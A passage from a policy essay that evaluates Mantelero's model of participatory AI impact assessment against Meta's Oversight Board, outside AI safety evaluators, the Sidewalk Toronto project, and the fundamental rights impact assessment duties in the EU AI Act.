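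On 2 December 2026 the board took another such case, announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had disabled an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and had posted nothing except a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The board invited public comment on how Meta should judge such accounts. It has taken comments since its earliest cases, so Mantelero was perhaps too quick to say that the board gave affected groups no voice, though an invitation to comment mainly helps people who know the board exists.

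His main objection still holds. Meta's Oversight Board reviews whether the company has acted in line with "its own policies, values and human rights commitments", according to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The newer cases cover more kinds of enforcement, but in them the board does not consider whether Meta should run its advertising business or rank posts as it does.

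The Oversight Board's influence is difficult to measure. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, reported that Meta had implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the figure at 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations the company is still exploring. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, objected to this kind of count because it measures whether Meta adopts a change, not whether users are better off. She found that the board had achieved real independence and useful reforms but had avoided the hardest questions.

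The five-year review includes a few better measures. For example, Instagram posts with a slogan against Iran's supreme leader rose by 29% after Meta stopped treating the slogan as a threat.

Opinions differ on how independent the board is. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust and cannot take back committed money over a decision it dislikes, but it commits the money only a couple of years at a time. In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, law professor Kate Klonick, who has chronicled the board's development, said this made members less willing to push back, since many would rather keep the pay. In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules without warning the board, which responded by welcoming the company's plans to change its fact-checking. According to Platformer, the board then said little or nothing about a series of scandals at Meta,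 including the discovery that company policy allowed chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children.

The board was blunter in October 2026, when its co-chairs criticised Meta over elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta's funding of the board evidently did not prevent this criticism. The co-chairs objected to Meta's removal of activists' accounts in the United States before the midterms, and to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. They also complained that Meta still had no public measures of how well its election work performed, although the board had asked for them after Brazil's 2022 election.

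### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders see more of their work. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company gave six staff of the independent nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes access within an agreed scope for four outside organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

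These evaluators assess safety risks rather than community values, and Mantelero does not compare them with ethics boards himself. He worried that Axon's non-disclosure agreements could stop outsiders from publishing. The comparison suggests that a company can show outsiders confidential material without that restriction, although Anthropic and OpenAI still decided which evaluators got access.

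## Participation by affected people, and what European law took up

Mantelero wants the people who will be affected by an AI system to take part in assessing it alongside the experts. An outside evaluator can inspect a system without meeting any of these people.

Mantelero separates rights-holders, the people whose rights a system may affect, from stakeholders such as NGOs and public bodies. For example, a students' union might offer to speak for applicants whom a university ranks by software, but the applicants are not yet students and did not elect the union. Mantelero thinks that spokespersons often fail to represent most of the people concerned, and that consulting them is therefore no substitute for direct participation. In 2018, he proposed a larger role for organised stakeholders in places where the law protects rights poorly and speaking up could put people in danger.

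### From optional to required

The 2018 design let the data controller decide whether to involve affected people. The controller could decline any suggestion to consult them, whether it came from the questionnaire or the committee. Mantelero wrote that engagement is not optional in a full human rights impact assessment (HRIA) of a company's business, but that a single data processing operation may have so little impact that engagement is "superfluous".

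By 2022 Mantelero wanted any comprehensive AI law to make participation part of the assessment, at least in high-impact cases. That leaves open what counts as high impact. His human rights impact assessment (HRIA) grades effects on rights from low to very high, which could supply a threshold, but the social part of the assessment has no such scale. A system that offends local values without harming anyone's rights might therefore never count as high-impact.

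Mantelero wants affected people to participate mainly because experts have biases. People who know a neighbourhood or a workplace may raise problems the experts missed, or see a familiar problem differently. If they agree with the experts, the assessment is better supported. Participation also helps the experts understand how a right works in a particular setting and examine the effects on separate groups. He considers participation crucial in the social part of the assessment, since no charter records what a community values.

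Mantelero also gives a democratic reason for participation. He thinks that where AI systems help to make decisions, participation can be a human right in itself, under the right to take part in public affairs. This argument works well for a city or a welfare office, but it gives the customers of a private company a much weaker claim to participate.

Mantelero also expects participation to increase trust in AI. But a good consultation may reveal that a system is worse than people thought, and it should then reduce their trust. An organisation that consults people mainly to win their trust has a motive to avoid that result.

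### How he would run it

The experts begin with desk research to identify whose interests the system may affect, then decide whom to approach. Mantelero wants social scientists to help design the interviews, focus groups or other methods, because this takes skills that lawyers usually lack. Participants receive neutral, accessible information about the project and the technology. If the plans contain trade secrets, the organisation can limit what it discloses or ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. The assessors must keep private what participants tell them about themselves. Afterwards, where possible, participants learn how their input changed the design.

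Affected people can participate while the organisation is choosing its goal, during development, and after release. Mantelero's example for the earliest stage is electronic voting. A government would begin by asking citizens whether they want to replace paper ballots at all. If they broadly agreed, developers would draw up one or more proposals, collect comments, revise the designs and repeat the process.

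The order matters because people can only choose an alternative while one is still available. If the government consults citizens after it has bought voting machines, they can discuss the screen layout but are unlikely to bring back paper ballots. The history of technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society, supports Mantelero's view. In *Governing AI Through Assessment*, Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) trace it from the office that the US Congress created in 1972 to later versions that involve citizens directly. They conclude that participation has to start early, and that consulting people at the end of development may even create controversy.

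Electronic voting is an unusually easy case, though, because everyone knows who the voters are and a public authority makes one decision for all of them. Many organisations instead buy a finished product from a company that designed it for customers in several countries. A university buying ranking software this way can still ask applicants and teachers whether to use it, but they had no say in how the company built it.

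### Beside the committee

Mantelero accepts that ethics committees in other fields have benefited from lay members, but he prefers to limit his proposed committee to specialists and hear from affected people separately.

His reason is that an AI system may affect many scattered people who belong to no organisation, and the experts often cannot identify them until after an initial assessment, when the committee already exists. He makes an exception for groups that are obvious from the start, such as students facing an admissions program, who could join the assessment team. He would still use other methods too, because a few students cannot represent everyone.

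This arrangement can reach more people than a committee with one or two lay seats, but it gives them less power. Committee members see the documents, question the developers and help write the conclusions, whereas focus group participants depend on the experts to pass on what they said. The arrangement is also in tension with Mantelero's complaint that Axon's board had no representatives of the communities its products affect. Most of his own committees would have none either, although people outside them would at least have a formal way to be heard. A committee could avoid the timing problem by adding lay members once its initial assessment has identified the main groups.

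### The warning from Toronto

Mantelero's main example of participation going wrong is a smart-city project in Toronto. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development corporation, hired Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, to draw up a plan for the Quayside district. The plan covered transport, buildings and energy, but also social services and how citizens would take part in governing the area.

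Sidewalk proposed an Urban Data Trust to approve any collection or use of data in the district. Its board would have had five members: an expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one representative each from the community, the public sector, universities and business. Its contracts might have let it enter property and remove the sensors of organisations that broke the rules. The proposal was abandoned because of objections to it.

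Mantelero concluded that residents should have been involved from the earliest stage, and that projects on this scale need independent assessors who examine all the technologies together. He also objected to a company and an ad hoc body taking over decisions that belong to democratic government. In his view, a city should decide whether to use AI at all, which he calls "Question Zero", before a supplier's plan settles the matter.

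On paper, the Urban Data Trust had several things Mantelero looks for in a committee, including varied expertise, a community member and more power than most advisory boards. But Sidewalk had designed the trust, and the main thing it would oversee was Sidewalk's own project, a conflict of interest that including a community member did not fix.

The Toronto project is weaker evidence about consultation itself. Mantelero cites it as a case of "participation washing", consultation staged to steer people towards an outcome already chosen, but he gives little detail about how this happened in Toronto. Sidewalk withdrew in May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty, so it is hard to know whether earlier participation would have saved the project or ended it sooner.

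### Other risks and his remedies

To guard against participation washing, Mantelero would make independent experts, rather than the system's manufacturer, responsible for the assessment. This helps only if the experts really are independent, and he does not specify who appoints and pays them.

Another problem is that volunteers tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, and small groups with strong opinions may dominate the discussion. Online consultations leave out people who don't use the technology. Mantelero's 2018 article describes a similar gap in a Boston app that detected potholes through residents' phones. Poorer and older residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so the city had to correct for the streets the app missed. Some participants may also be covert lobbyists who present a company's position as ordinary public opinion.

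Mantelero regards these problems as well known, with established solutions. Organisers can select participants instead of waiting for volunteers, and offer incentives to people on low incomes. They can also use deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of people answers questions about a subject, studies and discusses it, and then answers the questions again. Selecting participants also makes covert lobbying harder, because a lobbyist cannot simply sign up.

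These methods cost money, and too many meetings wear people out. Mantelero would therefore limit participation to what is strictly necessary, and in simpler cases would accept a few interviews or an open consultation. An open consultation is a poor way to save money, because anyone can respond and it therefore attracts the unrepresentative volunteers and hidden lobbyists he worries about. The experts would probably learn more from a dozen interviews with carefully chosen people.

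In 2018 Mantelero added that decision-makers should not use engagement to escape responsibility. For example, a mayor who installs cameras after a favourable consultation is still responsible for that decision.

### Who decides who is heard?

Participation should correct the experts' oversights, but the experts decide whom to invite. If they overlook a group at the start, its members may never get the chance to point out the mistake. Mantelero recognises that misjudging an interest at this stage can affect a whole project, and he expects participation to reveal further groups. That works when the participants happen to know about the groups that were left out.

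Mantelero's earlier work shows why experts often won't identify everyone they should consult. In 2018 he pointed out that algorithms sort people into groups whose members do not know each other and may not know that the group exists. He described an American insurer that monitored its customers' driving and counted late-night trips against them. This penalised people on low incomes, who are more likely to work night shifts. An expert planning a consultation might think of older or disabled drivers, but people who drive home late at night have no association to invite.

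Random selection would help, because it can include people nobody thought to look for. If one customer in 20 worked nights, a random panel of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. That person would still have to realise that the night-time rule was a problem and say so. The experts could also publish their list of affected groups early, let anyone propose an addition, and check the system's results for groups that do unexpectedly badly. These measures would weaken the objection, but the experts would still control the process.

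### What Article 27 requires

In 2022 Mantelero argued that the proposals for AI regulation in Europe gave too little weight to participation. His criticism also largely applies to the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024.

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. According to Masai and colleagues, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, and what harm it could do them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and how the organisation will reduce the risks. It must update the assessment when these things change.

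The organisation does not have to speak to anyone in the groups it lists. The European Parliament wanted organisations to involve representatives of affected people "to best extent possible", including equality bodies and consumer protection agencies, but the final article omits this. Only recital 96 in the preamble remains, under which organisations "could" involve such representatives, independent experts and civil society groups. Data protection law is slightly stronger. Under the GDPR, a data controller carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

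A public university that ranks applicants by software would therefore have to assess the risk of discrimination, but it could do so with its own staff and without consulting applicants. It would not have to consider alternatives such as hiring more readers or holding a lottery. Masai and colleagues cite the criticism that risk regulation of this kind generally takes an organisation's use of the technology as given and tries to fix the technology's faults. Mantelero uses his substitution rate to question that assumption.

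The duty has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed its start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as admissions and credit scoring. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

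The European Union also told its AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, to provide a questionnaire for the FRIA, "including through an automated tool". Organisations can reuse relevant parts of a DPIA when they complete the questionnaire. An automated questionnaire is even further than an ordinary one from the local discussion of values that Mantelero has in mind.

### HUDERIA and Mantelero's later work

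The Council of Europe gives participation more attention. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing what AI systems may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its four parts is a process for engaging stakeholders, which helps assessors learn whom a system may affect and check their ideas about harms and remedies. However, HUDERIA is not legally binding, and it recommends engagement only "as appropriate", so organisations that find consultation inconvenient will probably decide it is not appropriate. The Council's treaty on AI uses similar language about considering the views of people whose rights are at stake.

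Mantelero has concentrated on the rights part of his model. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) set out the key elements of a template for the new assessment. Masai and colleagues, drawing on this article and another scholar's work, describe the FRIA as a task for experts that does not require stakeholder participation. Experts thus keep a role, but it is to help an organisation meet its legal duty. The Act does not give them a separate committee or a mandate to investigate local values.

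The Act's standard for rights may also be looser than that of Mantelero's HRESIA. Masai and colleagues quote his explanation that under the Act a risk "may remain high, albeit mitigated, if justified by the potential benefits". Under HRESIA, a system that violates rights cannot proceed, whatever its benefits. The two rules are compatible, because a high risk is not yet a violation, but the Act's is easier for an organisation to satisfy.

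The Catalan data protection authority published a FRIA model based on Mantelero's method in January 2025, with worked cases from education, staff management, cancer treatment and services for older people. These cases are the closest thing so far to a practical trial of his ideas, and evidence that organisations can apply the rights assessment to real systems. But a FRIA has no social module, so they cannot show whether a committee could find out what a community values, or whether residents would persuade anyone to choose an alternative without AI.

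His change of emphasis is understandable, because organisations will soon need a FRIA and will look for a method. But no law requires them to ask whether a lawful system is acceptable to the people living near it.

### What civil society has asked for

Human rights bodies and campaigners have tried to restore some participation through guidance on the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). In April 2025 the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the European Commission for meaningful public consultation on the FRIA questionnaire and for guidance on carrying out the assessment. The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have since produced *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities.

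By June 2026 the campaigners were mostly defending existing safeguards. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations welcomed the survival of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) after industry pressure to remove or replace it. But they feared that organisations would point to an existing data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and skip the rest of the FRIA. They wrote that most data controllers concentrate on data security in a DPIA, and Mantelero had made the same complaint about DPIA templates in 2018. They wanted a FRIA to cover imbalances of power, working conditions and people's ability to challenge a decision, because some of these problems can arise even when a system uses no personal data.

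EDRi also criticised how the EU had made the change, saying the Commission had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry, without a robust public-interest consultation or proper use of the Advisory Forum that the Act provides for. The Forum now has 174 members from civil society, universities and industry, whom the Commission chose from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI advisory forum*. In an open letter of April 2026 (ECNL, 2026), Access Now, Amnesty International and other groups asked for practical measures to help civil society take part in carrying out and enforcing the Act, including outside the Forum.

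In Mantelero's terms, these are mostly demands on behalf of stakeholders. The Forum's members can advise the Commission on standards and on problems with the Act. A better questionnaire might prompt a university to consult its applicants, but unless the law changes again, the university can leave the questions about consultation blank.
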